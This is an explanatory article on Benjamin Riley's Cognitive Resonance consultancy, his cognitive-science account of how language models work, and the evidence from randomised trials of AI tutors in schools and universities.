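# Benjamin Riley's Cognitive Resonance and its use of cognitive science to explain AI

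## Why Riley founded Cognitive Resonance and what it aims to do

Cognitive Resonance is a small American consultancy that explains generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) by comparing it with human thinking. Benjamin Riley, a lawyer who moved into education policy, launched it in April 2024 and runs it. He calls it a "think and do" tank. Its website (see *Resources*) has sections for workshops, consulting and speaking, and links to the free weekly newsletter Riley writes on the publishing platform Substack.

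The comparison draws on cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember, learn and reason. Before turning to AI, Riley had spent most of a decade bringing the field's findings about memory and learning into teacher training, and he had already taken part in a long argument about technology in schools.

### A career in education, outside the classroom

Riley took degrees at the University of Washington and Yale Law School and served as a deputy attorney general for California, according to *Benjamin Riley*, a short biography from the National Education Policy Center. He worked on education policy there, he said in My EdTech Life's podcast interview *Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*. He then became policy director of the NewSchools Venture Fund, which funds new models of schooling, and stayed for five years, according to The 74's *Benjamin Riley*, a July 2024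 interview by Greg Toppo. The fund also backed education-technology entrepreneurs, whose products Riley later criticized.

After researching schools in New Zealand, Riley founded Deans for Impact, a nonprofit that enlisted the deans of university education schools to bring cognitive science into teacher preparation. He led it for eight years before announcing his departure in April 2022, and Deans for Impact (2022) named Valerie Sakimura to take over that October. ChatGPT came out a month after the handover, so AI chatbots can hardly have been his reason for leaving. But he already held a conviction that he later used to argue against them. "Humans are social creatures, and learning a social endeavor," he said in Deans for Impact's *DFI announces search for next executive director* (2022).

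Riley openly says that he has never been a classroom teacher. In *Selling a story that's lost the plot*, a newsletter post from October, Riley (2026) placed himself in education's "chattering class" of funders, policy people and conference speakers, few of whom have taught much in schools. Some fifteen years earlier he had favoured a strongly teacher-led classroom, but he now thinks the amount of direct instruction has little to do with whether students learn anything meaningful. He credits this change of mind to the many lessons he has watched in the United States and New Zealand. He writes about how children learn as an advocate who reads the research and knows the researchers, so his claims need support from that research.

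### The argument over personalised learning

A decade before the chatbots, personalised learning was fashionable. The term was loose, but most people used it to mean that technology should give students more control over what they studied, when, and how fast. Riley attacked the idea in a blog post called "Don't Personalize Learning". Annie Murphy Paul (2016), in *Against 'Personalized Learning'*, recalled that the post "kicked up a fuss". Riley made a fuller case in *Should Personalization Be the Future of Learning?* (Riley and Hernandez), a printed debate that grew out of blog posts from 2014. Alex Hernandez, a partner at the Charter School Growth Fund, argued for personalisation.

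Riley disputed two claims. The first was that students learn more when they choose their own path through a subject. He replied that what children can learn depends on what they already know, and that beginners are badly placed to judge what should come next. In *Personalization vs. How People Learn*, an article for ASCD, an association of educators, he explained why prior knowledge matters. Facts in long-term memory free up working memory, which holds the little that a person is thinking about at the moment, and so leave more room for solving problems. A student who skips those facts makes all the later work harder.

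The other claim was that students learn more when they set their own pace. Riley drew on Daniel Willingham, a cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia, and on an idea that recurs in his later writing about AI: learning requires effortful thinking, which people tend to avoid. As Willingham puts it, our minds "are not built to think". Riley compares the effort to a workout at the gym. A child who sets the pace will often choose a slow one and fall behind. The next lesson is then harder because the child knows less, so the child slows down again and eventually gives up on school.

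Hernandez agreed that many students choose badly when nobody helps them, but said that schools that had adopted personalised learning did help them, by setting a minimum pace, coaching students and teaching in small groups. He also thought Riley was too kind to the ordinary classroom. In his twin sons' kindergarten class, some children were reading chapter books while others were learning the sounds of letters, and he argued that no single teacher could give all of them timely feedback. Riley replied that anyone who wanted to reorganise schools around an idea should bring evidence that it worked, and that so far he saw none.

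In *AI is not doomed to fail in education*, an open letter to Robin Lake, who heads an education research centre, Riley (2024) recalled predicting that personalised learning would fail spectacularly, and added, "I was right." One of his examples is AltSchool, a heavily funded venture that collapsed. The collapse suggests that AltSchool's backers expected too much, but it is weaker evidence for Riley's explanation, since a school business can fail because of rent, fees or management, regardless of what its pupils learn.

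In the same letter Riley maintained that AI had revived the old vision, with some of the same promoters, and had fixed none of its flaws. The objection about pace applies directly to AI, because a chatbot that will write a student's essay makes it easier to avoid effort than a slow timetable did. But the objection about path does not necessarily apply, because a teacher can set the order of the lessons and have software tutor students within it, so that no child chooses what to learn next. Riley needed another argument against that arrangement, about how much the software can understand of a student's thinking, and to make it he had to find out how the software worked.

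### From ChatGPT to the launch

Riley did not start out as a doubter. He had followed AI loosely, with help from the writings of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, but he was more interested in human minds. When he first tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, its human-like conversation stunned him and scared him a little. He told My EdTech Life that he texted his father, a neuroscientist, "Dad, have we done it?" His father was just as amazed.

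Riley then took up generative AI as a side interest and spent about a year talking with researchers. He wanted a mental model of it, meaning a simplified picture of how it works that is good enough to predict what it will do. Most drivers have a mental model of a car that tells them it needs more distance to stop on a wet road, though few could draw the brakes. Riley came to think that cognitive science could provide a similar model of AI that any reasonably educated adult could follow, and he wanted to share it.

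Riley gave a more combative reason in *Generative AI in Education*, an essay published in the policy journal Education Next the month Cognitive Resonance launched. Thomas Edison predicted in 1913 that films would make schoolbooks obsolete within ten years, and Riley saw the forecasts about AI as the latest in the same line. He asked why people in education keep believing such promises. His answer, one of many possible, was that people misjudge what technology can do for learning because they don't understand how humans learn. If he is right, teaching people about their own minds would counter hype about technology, and that is roughly Cognitive Resonance's business plan. The essay does not show that this reason outweighs others, such as the money to be made from selling software to schools.

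### The founding statement

Riley set out two aims for Cognitive Resonance in its newsletter's first post, *Building Human Knowledge to Halt AI Hype*. He wants to influence how people think about generative AI, using cognitive science to make it "more intelligible and less mysterious", and to influence what they do with it. The second aim depends on the first, because people who know a tool's strengths and weaknesses can better choose when to use it.

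In the statement, long-term success means that people no longer treat generative AI as an inexplicable "black box", and that they use it in ways that benefit society and are "in harmony with human cognition". That last phrase is the closest the statement comes to explaining the organisation's name. Riley set no number or date for either goal, so success would be hard to judge. The website reports more than 25,000 downloads of the organisation's first publication, *Education Hazards of Generative AI*, a guide for educators by Riley and Bruno (2024), but downloads measure reach, not whether people understand and use AI differently.

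Specialists call AI systems a "black box" because even the engineers who build them cannot fully trace why a given system produced a given answer. Riley promises something more modest than a solution to that problem. He offers a mental model that lets a teacher anticipate the sort of mistake a chatbot is likely to make without knowing what happened inside it, much as a driver can anticipate how the brakes will behave without knowing how they work.

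Subscribers could expect four kinds of post:

- essays comparing how humans think with how generative AI produces its output
- short summaries of new research on what the technology can do
- conversations with people who think hard, and pragmatically, about cognition and AI
- now and then a "snarky piece" on the worst of the overhype

Riley called the general outlook a "pragmatic perspective" and placed it between the claim that generative AI will improve every part of life and the suggestion that AI will become sentient, turn on people and cause human extinction. He sees AI as a tool that is impressive in some respects and worrying in others, and he thinks people should learn enough about it to decide for themselves whether and how to use it. In the letter to Lake, he compared AI to a hammer, which is useful for driving a nail but harmful if used on someone's head.

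The statement opposes hype more than doom, so its position is less central than it looks. Its title and the fourth kind of post both call for halting hype, and nothing comparable is directed at people who predict doom. Riley also attributes to those people the belief that AI would have feelings, which many of them do not hold. Someone can fear that a very capable system will do catastrophic damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal without supposing that it feels anything. The statement is most reliable as a guide to Riley's later writing where it promises to challenge exaggerated claims, especially those about schools.

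Cognitive Resonance's "About" page still had almost the same text in 2026, but the newsletter now goes beyond the list. By September 2026, its tone had hardened and it included Riley's own investigative reporting on a private school company, as in Riley (2026), *FOURTH REPORT*.

### Minds and models side by side

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might follow. It then picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process many times to produce a reply. Developers train the model further so that its continuations read as helpful answers.

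Riley therefore warns against trusting an LLM the way people trust a calculator. A calculator gives the same correct answer to a sum every time, and decades of using calculators and spreadsheets have taught people to trust computer output. An LLM uses probabilities to generate its answers. They are very often true, but the same process also produces false answers in equally confident prose.

The contrast with a teacher depends on theory of mind, the ability to infer what another person knows, believes or feels. Suppose a pupil adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. A good teacher sees that the pupil has added the numerators and then the denominators, and knows which idea to reteach. Riley wrote in Education Next that no LLM then in existence could form anything like a robust theory of what was happening in a user's mind, and cited as evidence an algebra exchange with Khanmigo, the AI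 tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy. He added that people develop this ability by talking and working with others, as they do in school every day.

The investor Marc Andreessen has praised LLMs as infinitely patient teachers. Riley told The 74 that students need something closer to an impatient teacher, who works out what they bring to a task and then pushes them. He calls the LLM a tool of "cognitive automation" because it does mental work so that people don't have to. That may be its whole appeal in an office, but schoolwork is meant to make students do the effortful thinking themselves. Riley worries most about students who find school hardest, since they have the most to gain in the short run from avoiding that effort. He raised this in 2024 as a fear about where things were heading and had no measurements to support it.

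Riley thinks comparing human thought with AI helps people understand both. Cognitive science gives them questions to ask about AI, such as what it remembers or whether it can tell what a student has misunderstood. AI produces fluent conversation in a quite different way from people, which makes it easier to notice some things about human thought that are often overlooked. In workshops he starts with human thought, since most people have no clear model of their own minds to compare with AI.

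The method has a weakness, though. "It predicts the next word" describes the task an LLM learned, but not what the system had to pick up to do that task well. Predicting the next line of a correct algebra solution, for instance, takes something that keeps track of the algebra. A program that lacks a theory of mind might also still help the pupil with the fractions, since it might recognise that mistake from thousands of earlier examples. In his letter to Lake, Riley lists things that LLMs do not do "the way humans do", among them thinking, reasoning and generalising, and concludes that they should not tutor children at present "and probably not ever". He even wondered how much empirical evidence the conclusion needed. Ten years earlier he had called the promises of personalised learning testable and asked to see the tests. His conclusion about LLM tutors should be tested too, because a system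 that does not reason as people do might still teach fractions well, and only a trial with students can show whether it does.

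## The guide and workshops that explain language models to educators

On August 7, 2024, Riley and Paul Bruno of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released *Education Hazards of Generative AI*, a guide meant to give schools a working understanding of LLMs. They wrote it for teachers, principals, district administrators, parents, students and policymakers, and called it an introduction that was "far from comprehensive".

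Thirteen named people and some anonymous reviewers commented on drafts. They included Willingham; Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist who studies LLMs; the teachers Dylan Kane and Michael Pershan; and Jane Rosenzweig, director of Harvard's writing center, whom Riley describes as a friend. The group knew a good deal about memory, language and classrooms, but their having commented does not necessarily mean they endorsed the work.

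Riley told My EdTech Life that he used the titles of papers in the guide instead of academic citations, which can confuse people outside universities. Cognitive Resonance reports more than 25,000 downloads. A reading teacher commenting on the release post praised the guide but said the problem would be getting administrators to read it.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

In *Don't Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns* (Langreo, 2024), an Education Week interview from the day of the release, Riley called an LLM a "prediction device." In training, a program adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, to make better guesses at the next word. The weights stay fixed when a teacher later types a question. The program cuts the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds its reply through the loop of scoring and choosing that LUMS (2026) set out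 in workshop slides.

After "The cat sat on the", for example, a model might give "mat" and "floor" high probabilities and "democracy" a low one, as University of Edinburgh's *Mathematics of LLMs* (2026) explains. Either of the likely words would do. In school, though, many questions have a right answer. Most of a tree's dry weight comes from carbon dioxide in the air, but plenty of people believe that it comes from the soil, and some of them write it down. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Most of a tree's dry weight comes from the". The probabilities here are invented, and a good current model would do much better:

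| Next word | Probability | Probability at a lower "temperature" |
|---|---|---|
| air | 55% | 75% |
| soil | 30% | 22% |
| water | 10% | 2% |
| sun | 5% | 1% |

The program draws one word at random according to these odds. If twenty pupils ask, about eleven will read "air" and six will read "soil", and all of them will get an equally confident sentence. The chosen word affects everything after it. After "soil", the most likely continuation may be an explanation of how roots take up minerals, so one unlucky draw can lead to a whole wrong paragraph. A calculator's answer never varies because it doesn't draw at random.

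The last column shows the effect of temperature, a setting that raises or lowers the chance of drawing less likely words. At 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Students can try this in USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), an exercise with a small live model. They type "The most important thing about education is" and see the ten most likely next words, ranked by probability.

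At the lowest temperature, the program always picks the most likely word, so its answers hardly vary. But if "soil" were the most likely word, every pupil would get the wrong answer. Riley's comparison with a calculator therefore conflates consistency with accuracy. Teachers mostly need the warning about accuracy, since a chatbot that gives the same answer five times may still be wrong.

### From the model to the classroom

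Riley and Bruno arranged the guide around four questions, which Youth Today's *The Education Hazards of Generative AI* lists with their answers:

- Do LLMs learn the way humans do? No.
- Can they reason? Not like humans.
- Does AI make what schools teach obsolete? No.
- Will LLMs become smarter than humans? No one knows.

The first answer is partly explained by the model's fixed weights. When a pupil corrects a chatbot, the model normally does not change. The correction stays in the text of the conversation, and some products also save notes for later conversations. A teacher who keeps seeing the same mistake, by contrast, can change how they teach the topic.

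Riley worries most about the use of LLMs as tutors, because they lack theory of mind and spare students effort. He advises against using chatbots as tutors at all. His premises don't fully support this advice, since a chatbot tutor could withhold answers and make the student work.

Riley is much less critical of using AI for lesson planning. He has no problem with a teacher asking for a 60-minute lesson for Friday, looking over the draft, and keeping what is useful, because the teacher has the knowledge to judge it. This advice follows from the account of prediction, in which a draft is likely text that somebody has to check. But checking can easily use up the time a teacher saves on writing, and Riley told My EdTech Life that nobody can expect teachers to double-check everything AI generates, so they have to be selective.

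Checking for factual errors may not be enough, either. An opinion essay in Education Week (2025) cites a study of 310 AI-written social studies plans, which tended to emphasise rote memorisation. Kirschner argues similarly in *Efficient ≠ Good* that producing text quickly is not the same as teaching well. He draws on *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a randomised field experiment by Alp Sungu, Benjamin Lira and Angela Duckworth. These are reasons to treat Riley's permission as narrower than it sounds, since the teacher has to judge the teaching in the plan as well as the facts.

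Riley also accepts the use of LLMs to make materials for students who are still learning English. He says they are suited to translation because they are language models. He relies on teachers to check lesson plans made with LLMs, but teachers often can't check a translation. A teacher who reads no Somali needs a colleague or parent who does to check a Somali worksheet. In both uses, the teacher, not the student, hands work to the chatbot, so the student still has to do the effortful thinking.

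The guide also covers assessment. If a chatbot draws its words at random, the same essay could get a B in the morning and a C in the afternoon, with persuasive comments both times. A teacher can test for this by submitting one essay several times. Even if the marks were consistent, a teacher who no longer reads the essays would no longer find out what the class has misunderstood.

Riley and Bruno say that AI does not make school knowledge obsolete. In the tree example, only someone who already knows some biology will be suspicious of the answer "soil". Riley told My EdTech Life that some evidence shows well-educated people gain the most from AI because they have knowledge to combine with it, and he fears that AI will widen gaps between students. He and Bruno also address the claim that students need AI for their future jobs, which Riley calls speculation. He told Langreo that computers changed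 the world, yet schools spend little time teaching children to use them.

All this advice depends on facts about students as well as LLMs. In *LLM Chatbots Are the Inscrutable Unknown Variable in Lesson Plans*, from a newsletter that appears to be Willingham's, dtwuva discusses the popular idea of using a chatbot as a writing partner and argues that the effects on students' thinking can be subtle and hard to predict. Even a teacher who knows how the software picks words may struggle to foresee which part of the writing a fifteen-year-old will hand over to it.

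### What next-word prediction leaves out

Cognitive Resonance still offered the 2024 guide on its website in 2026, and much of the guide's account remains accurate. A typical chatbot still builds a reply token by token from probabilities. Its replies vary, and false ones read as smoothly as true ones. But Riley told Langreo that an LLM makes its predictions "purely by statistical correlations between associations of words". That description was incomplete in 2024 and is a poor one for the leading models now.

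One omission is reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards good results. The model might write full solutions to thousands of algebra problems while another program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to correct answers. If the tree question were among the problems, the probability of "air" would climb towards 100%, however many people had written "soil". The probabilities come to reflect what earned a reward as well as what people tend to write. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it is much harder to score whether a pupil will still understand fractions next month.

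Models also now write out long workings before they answer. Each line becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict the next one, so it can try a method, test the result and start again. One badly sampled word therefore matters less. A model that began with "soil" might then consider a tree in a pot, where the soil hardly shrinks as the tree grows, and change its answer before the pupil saw anything.

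The third omission is tools. A chatbot can send 4,817 × 396 to a calculator and copy back 1,907,532. It can still send the wrong calculation, but the contrast between chatbot and calculator is weaker when the chatbot can use one. Tools also let a model act. UCF's *Coach for the Approach* (2025), a guide for university teachers, describes AI that finds emails with questions the syllabus already answers, then writes and sends the replies. A Stanford textbook uses "language model" in two senses, for a system that assigns probabilities to the next word and for an agent that converses and acts in the world, and Riley's account explains the first much better than the second.

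Riley wrote about these developments in his newsletter. Cognitive Resonance's *Sitemap* (2024), which lists the newsletter's posts, shows that he followed the guide with "The new version of ChatGPT might be a big deal" and, some weeks later, "What if today's LLMs are as good as it gets?" LLMs have improved since that post.

The guide's answer on reasoning, "Not like humans", has held up better than Riley's statement to Langreo that an LLM is "not reasoning", because a system can work through a proof correctly without doing it as a person would. But people who compare LLMs with human cognition, as Riley does, now disagree about even the milder answer. On Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued that LLM cognition is more human-like than people suppose. He drew his evidence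 from the ways cognitive scientists study humans. Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes how Sripada and his colleague Richard Lewis use the similarities to study human language and reasoning. For teachers, this means that "not like humans" is one side of a current scientific argument, although the work does not show that a chatbot understands a struggling pupil.

The improvements affect some of the guide's warnings more than others. As errors become rarer, checking any given page for false statements matters less, although people also check less carefully when they seldom find any. The warning about effort does not depend on errors, because a chatbot that gets every algebra problem right does a student's homework even better than one that sometimes gets them wrong. Riley's strongest advice to schools therefore depends on his account of how people learn, and would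 still hold if his account of LLMs needed revision.

### Two meanings of AI literacy

People often describe Riley's work as AI literacy, a term he hesitates to use. He told My EdTech Life that many organisations use it while promoting AI, teaching people to write better prompts but skipping problems such as bias. By AI literacy he means having a mental model of how the systems work, including why nobody should simply trust their output, and understanding the harm they can do to society. He would add a better understanding of how humans think and learn from each other.

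Educators Technology's *AI Literacy and AI Competency* (2026) reports a similar distinction, in different words, from an editorial by the researcher Thomas Chiu. He reserves "literacy" for understanding what AI is, roughly how it works, what it can and cannot do, and what ethical questions it raises, and treats competency separately. This distinction would settle much of the argument over the word "literacy", but not whether schools should spend time on literacy or competency.

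In practice the two also overlap. Microsoft (2025) reviews evidence on AI and learning and offers teachers guidance on when and how to use the tools in the classroom. Deciding when to use a tool requires some idea of what it does badly. A student who compares the results of several prompts may also learn something about how the model behaves. Riley's objection is strongest against courses that teach only prompting.

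Whether ethics belongs in the definition is a separate dispute. Mishra (2024), in *AI Literacy*, questions including it and points out that people do not treat print literacy this way. Riley has a good reply in the case of bias. He says an image generator asked for a "low-income school" will produce a stereotype because its training data contained it. Someone with the right mental model could have predicted that. Knowing about AI's environmental impact, however, may give someone a reason not to use a chatbot but will not help them predict its mistakes.

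Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, doubts that the phrase "AI literacy" is worth saving. He writes that, like media literacy and financial literacy, it names a vague competence that somebody proposes to teach and certify while many children still read badly. Second Breakfast's *Secret Agent Man* is harsher, and uses the term "literacy-laundering" in criticising a three-year deal under which Google and ISTE+ASCD would offer AI training to all six million American schoolteachers and higher education faculty. Riley joked that the partners planned "to destroy US education", which shows how little he expects of such training. ASCD, now part of ISTE+ASCD, had once published his article against personalised learning.

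### Workshops, talks and a sharper message

In the workshops, Riley teaches how people think before he explains LLMs as next-word predictors. He says this takes time, but the order suits his aims. Teachers who have just thought about how a child builds on prior knowledge have a definite example to compare with how an LLM generates text one token at a time. The order also puts the material that will go out of date most slowly first.

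Riley also reaches audiences outside his workshops. The ASU+GSV Summit, a large education-technology conference, has a speaker page for him, and he has appeared on the ERRR podcast, a show for teachers. In April 2026, he discussed "cognitive struggle" on Eh I's *The Limits of AI in the Classroom* and challenged the assumption that schools must adopt AI.

That challenge has become a larger part of what Riley offers educators. Two weeks after releasing the guide, he attacked an AI guidebook from Chicago's public schools in a Twitter thread that he said had 69,000 views within about a day. He objected especially to its side-by-side pictures of teaching with and without AI, which he called clichés. He wrote that he still hoped to stay in the "pragmatic center" but was prepared to be "the antithesis" of the prevailing enthusiasm. Cognitive Resonance's later *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI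 Is Inevitable” in Education* gives teachers ten ways to answer an AI enthusiast, including research findings, student protests and a poem. It presents arguments for only one side, and is far less useful than the 2024 guide to a teacher who wants to know what a chatbot will get wrong.

No one appears to have published an evaluation of the workshops, talks or consulting, or a detailed account of a session and its results. The nearest evidence is indirect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions of LLMs can change which mental abilities people attribute to them. A workshop that presents an LLM as a predictor might well change teachers' beliefs too. But Riley promises something more practical, a mental model good enough to anticipate what the software will do. This would be easy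 to test by asking teachers, before and after a session, to predict which of twenty classroom requests a current chatbot would get wrong.

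## The Khanmigo test and the evidence on AI tutors

Riley predicted that chatbots would fail as tutors for children, and researchers have since been able to test that prediction. He first argued for it publicly with an example from school algebra.

In his April 2024 essay for Education Next, a pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If P is the price of the pen, the crayon costs P − 2, and the solution takes four lines:

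- P + (P − 2) = 2.50
- 2P − 2 = 2.50
- 2P = 2.50 + 2 = 4.50
- P = 2.25

The pen costs $2.25 and the crayon 25 cents. Riley played the student and asked Khanmigo to help him simplify the equation. He got close to the answer, but the tutor kept questioning his steps. Eventually, according to The 74, it asked him to rethink the fact that 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, the addition in the third line. Riley had made no mistake, and Khanmigo never identified one.

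Riley knows algebra and could ignore the hints. He worried that an eighth-grader new to the subject might go back and "fix" a correct line, an effect he called "anti-learning". Khanmigo's design made this worse. Khan Academy built it to withhold answers and ask guiding questions, so a student wrongly told to think again had no answer to check against.

### Wrong sums and theory of mind

Riley concluded from the chat that Khanmigo gets simple mathematics wrong, often in his experience, and that it has no theory of mind, so it could not work out what he was thinking as he defended his steps. He considered the second problem arguably worse. He expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking, and replied that both sides were "arguing in the dark", since nobody had good data on how often the errors happened.

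When The 74 asked about errors, Khan Academy sent two of its blog posts. In one, it wrote that Khanmigo "occasionally makes mistakes, which we expected". It also pointed out that Khanmigo now used a calculator for numerical problems instead of the model's own predictions. Current models solve problems like this one reliably, so Khanmigo's arithmetic failure in the exchange doesn't show how well the software a school might buy now would perform.

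A calculator doesn't help a chatbot with theory of mind. But Riley's chat was weak evidence on that point, because a human tutor who believed that 2 + 2.5 made 4 would also have pressed him to check his work, however well she understood him. A fair test needs a student who gives a wrong answer. Many people immediately answer the pen and crayon problem by saying that the pen costs $2 and the crayon 50 cents. Those prices add up to $2.50 but differ by only $1.50. A good teacher would see that the student had mistaken the $2 difference for the price of the pen, and would ask how much more the pen cost than the crayon. Researchers could collect such wrong answers and compare a chatbot's diagnosis with a teacher's.

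They could also skip the diagnosis and measure whether students learn. Most of the evidence since 2024 comes from studies that do this. It can test Riley's advice against using chatbots as tutors, but it can't settle whether a chatbot has a theory of mind.

### Robin Lake's reply

Little of this evidence existed in July 2024, when The 74 published its interview with Riley and called AI another promise "destined to fail" in the headline. Robin Lake of the Center on Reinventing Public Education responded with an essay proposing a different question, which Riley quoted in his open letter: "how will we shape this transformation?"

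The letter's title, *AI is not doomed to fail in education*, corrected a headline. Riley said he had never made the headline's claim, and that it made no more sense about AI than about computers. He accepted Lake's question, with the reservation that it assumes an important transformation is under way. He wrote that he too was trying to shape the future, by stopping Lake and others from promoting uses of AI that might harm students. He argued that schools can limit AI, just as they can ban smartphones.

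Riley then went through Lake's evidence. It included a study of a Facebook group where teachers discussed AI and how much some of them liked it. Riley belonged to the group and said that what people told teachers there horrified him daily. An article by Michael Petrilli, president of the Fordham Institute, relied mostly on figures from companies that sold the tools. Another article cited two randomised trials. In one, with 1,136 participants, AI assistance led computer science teachers to take up students' contributions 13% more often. In the other, 29 mathematics teachers who had an AI coach set richer tasks.

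Riley granted that AI could be useful in such ways. He could have objected that both results concern what teachers did, and better teaching moves do not guarantee that students learn more. But his own case consisted largely of a screenshot and a list of things LLMs cannot do. Lake's question had the advantage that its answer could depend on how people set up and used the tool.

### The Wharton trial

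A week later Riley told Langreo that AI tools were "absolutely not going to be effective" as tutors for children and might do harm. As early evidence, he cited a trial from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which high-school students using ChatGPT learned less mathematics than students without it.

Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). They worked with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised material they had already studied in class and then took a test without AI.

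The researchers gave students different kinds of help during practice. A control group used only notes and the textbook. Another group also had "GPT Base", a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

| Compared with the control group | Grades in practice | Grades in the test without AI |
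|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | most of the harm gone |

Riley's summary was accurate about GPT Base but left out GPT Tutor. The comparison between them is good evidence for his account of learning, because both used the same underlying model and the damage appeared where students could get the chatbot to do the work. But it also undercuts his advice against all chatbot tutors, since the researchers removed most of the damage with hints and teachers' input. Students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well on practice problems as students without a chatbot, but the advantage vanished when they had to work alone. A school that judged either chatbot by practice grades would have overestimated how much students learned from it.

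Effortful thinking does not explain every result. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam that rewarded good performance. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. Students who had to read on their own before using the tutor learned less than those with unrestricted access, though on Riley's account they should have learned more. One possible reason is that students with a reward at stake had little interest in letting a chatbot think for them.

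### Sierra Leone and Tennessee

In April 2024 Riley wrote that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that these tools improved learning at scale. Some such evidence had appeared by mid-2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that favours asking questions over giving solutions. Teachers set the aims of each lesson, wrote starter prompts, sat students in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards.

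After eight weeks, students in those classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the rest. That gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

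This contradicts Riley's flat prediction that AI tutoring would not work. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot used on its own, because the teacher chose the path through the subject, as Riley had wanted since the argument over personalised learning, and was in the room to notice confusion. Control classrooms had ordinary lessons, so nobody can separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs or having a new device.

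Riley had also expected students to use chatbots to avoid thinking. Students in Sierra Leone did this less as the weeks passed. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. The results give more support to Riley's fear for struggling students. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of starting skill. If the average student gained 0.26 standard deviations, one who began a standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

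Khanmigo itself had a much longer trial in Tennessee, with students who were already behind. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grades within 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice and, in most schools, other software. Over two years, the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. Khan Academy's exercises appear to produce similar gains per hour of practice without Khanmigo, so the chatbot may have added nothing.

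Khanmigo had few chances to add anything. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

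Riley was right that students tend to avoid effortful thinking, but he had expected them to do so by relying on the chatbot. Instead, they avoided Khanmigo because it made them work. The trial therefore shows no sign of the harm he feared, and it can't show how well Khanmigo understands a confused student, since confused students seldom wrote to it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, referring to Khanmigo's use as a good tutor. LA School Report describes a similar problem with another AI tutor, which students in one district used for about two minutes a week instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

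In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, preferred a larger figure from the Tennessee study, 0.14 standard deviations. He described it as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low did not isolate those students. They took the second-year effect on everyone assigned to the software, 0.084, and scaled it up because only about 60% were in the programme at any one time. The larger figure may be a fair estimate of the effect of a full year's participation, but it adds no new evidence about the tutor.

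Khan conceded that students seldom used Khanmigo, and said that Khan Academy had rebuilt the classroom version to make the tutor part of practice. Khan Academy had already tried a smaller change in January 2026, when it set the chat window to open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote. A separate small experiment was more encouraging for the redesign. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that a tutor can add some benefit to ordinary practice software if the exercises steer students to it after mistakes, although the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

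### Universities and human tutors

Riley's warning of harm has some support from a randomised university trial, reported by Jing Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the major studies in which students with AI tools did worse. Riley would expect this if students had let the tutor do their thinking. Worse results alone don't establish that they did, because a tutor that explained things differently from the lecturer could also have led them to do worse.

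Li and colleagues found the opposite in their own trial. They let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Bastani and Sungu, who worked on the Wharton trial, were among the researchers. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers counted only supervised exams on which students could not use AI, so the gain did not come from students handing in a chatbot's work.

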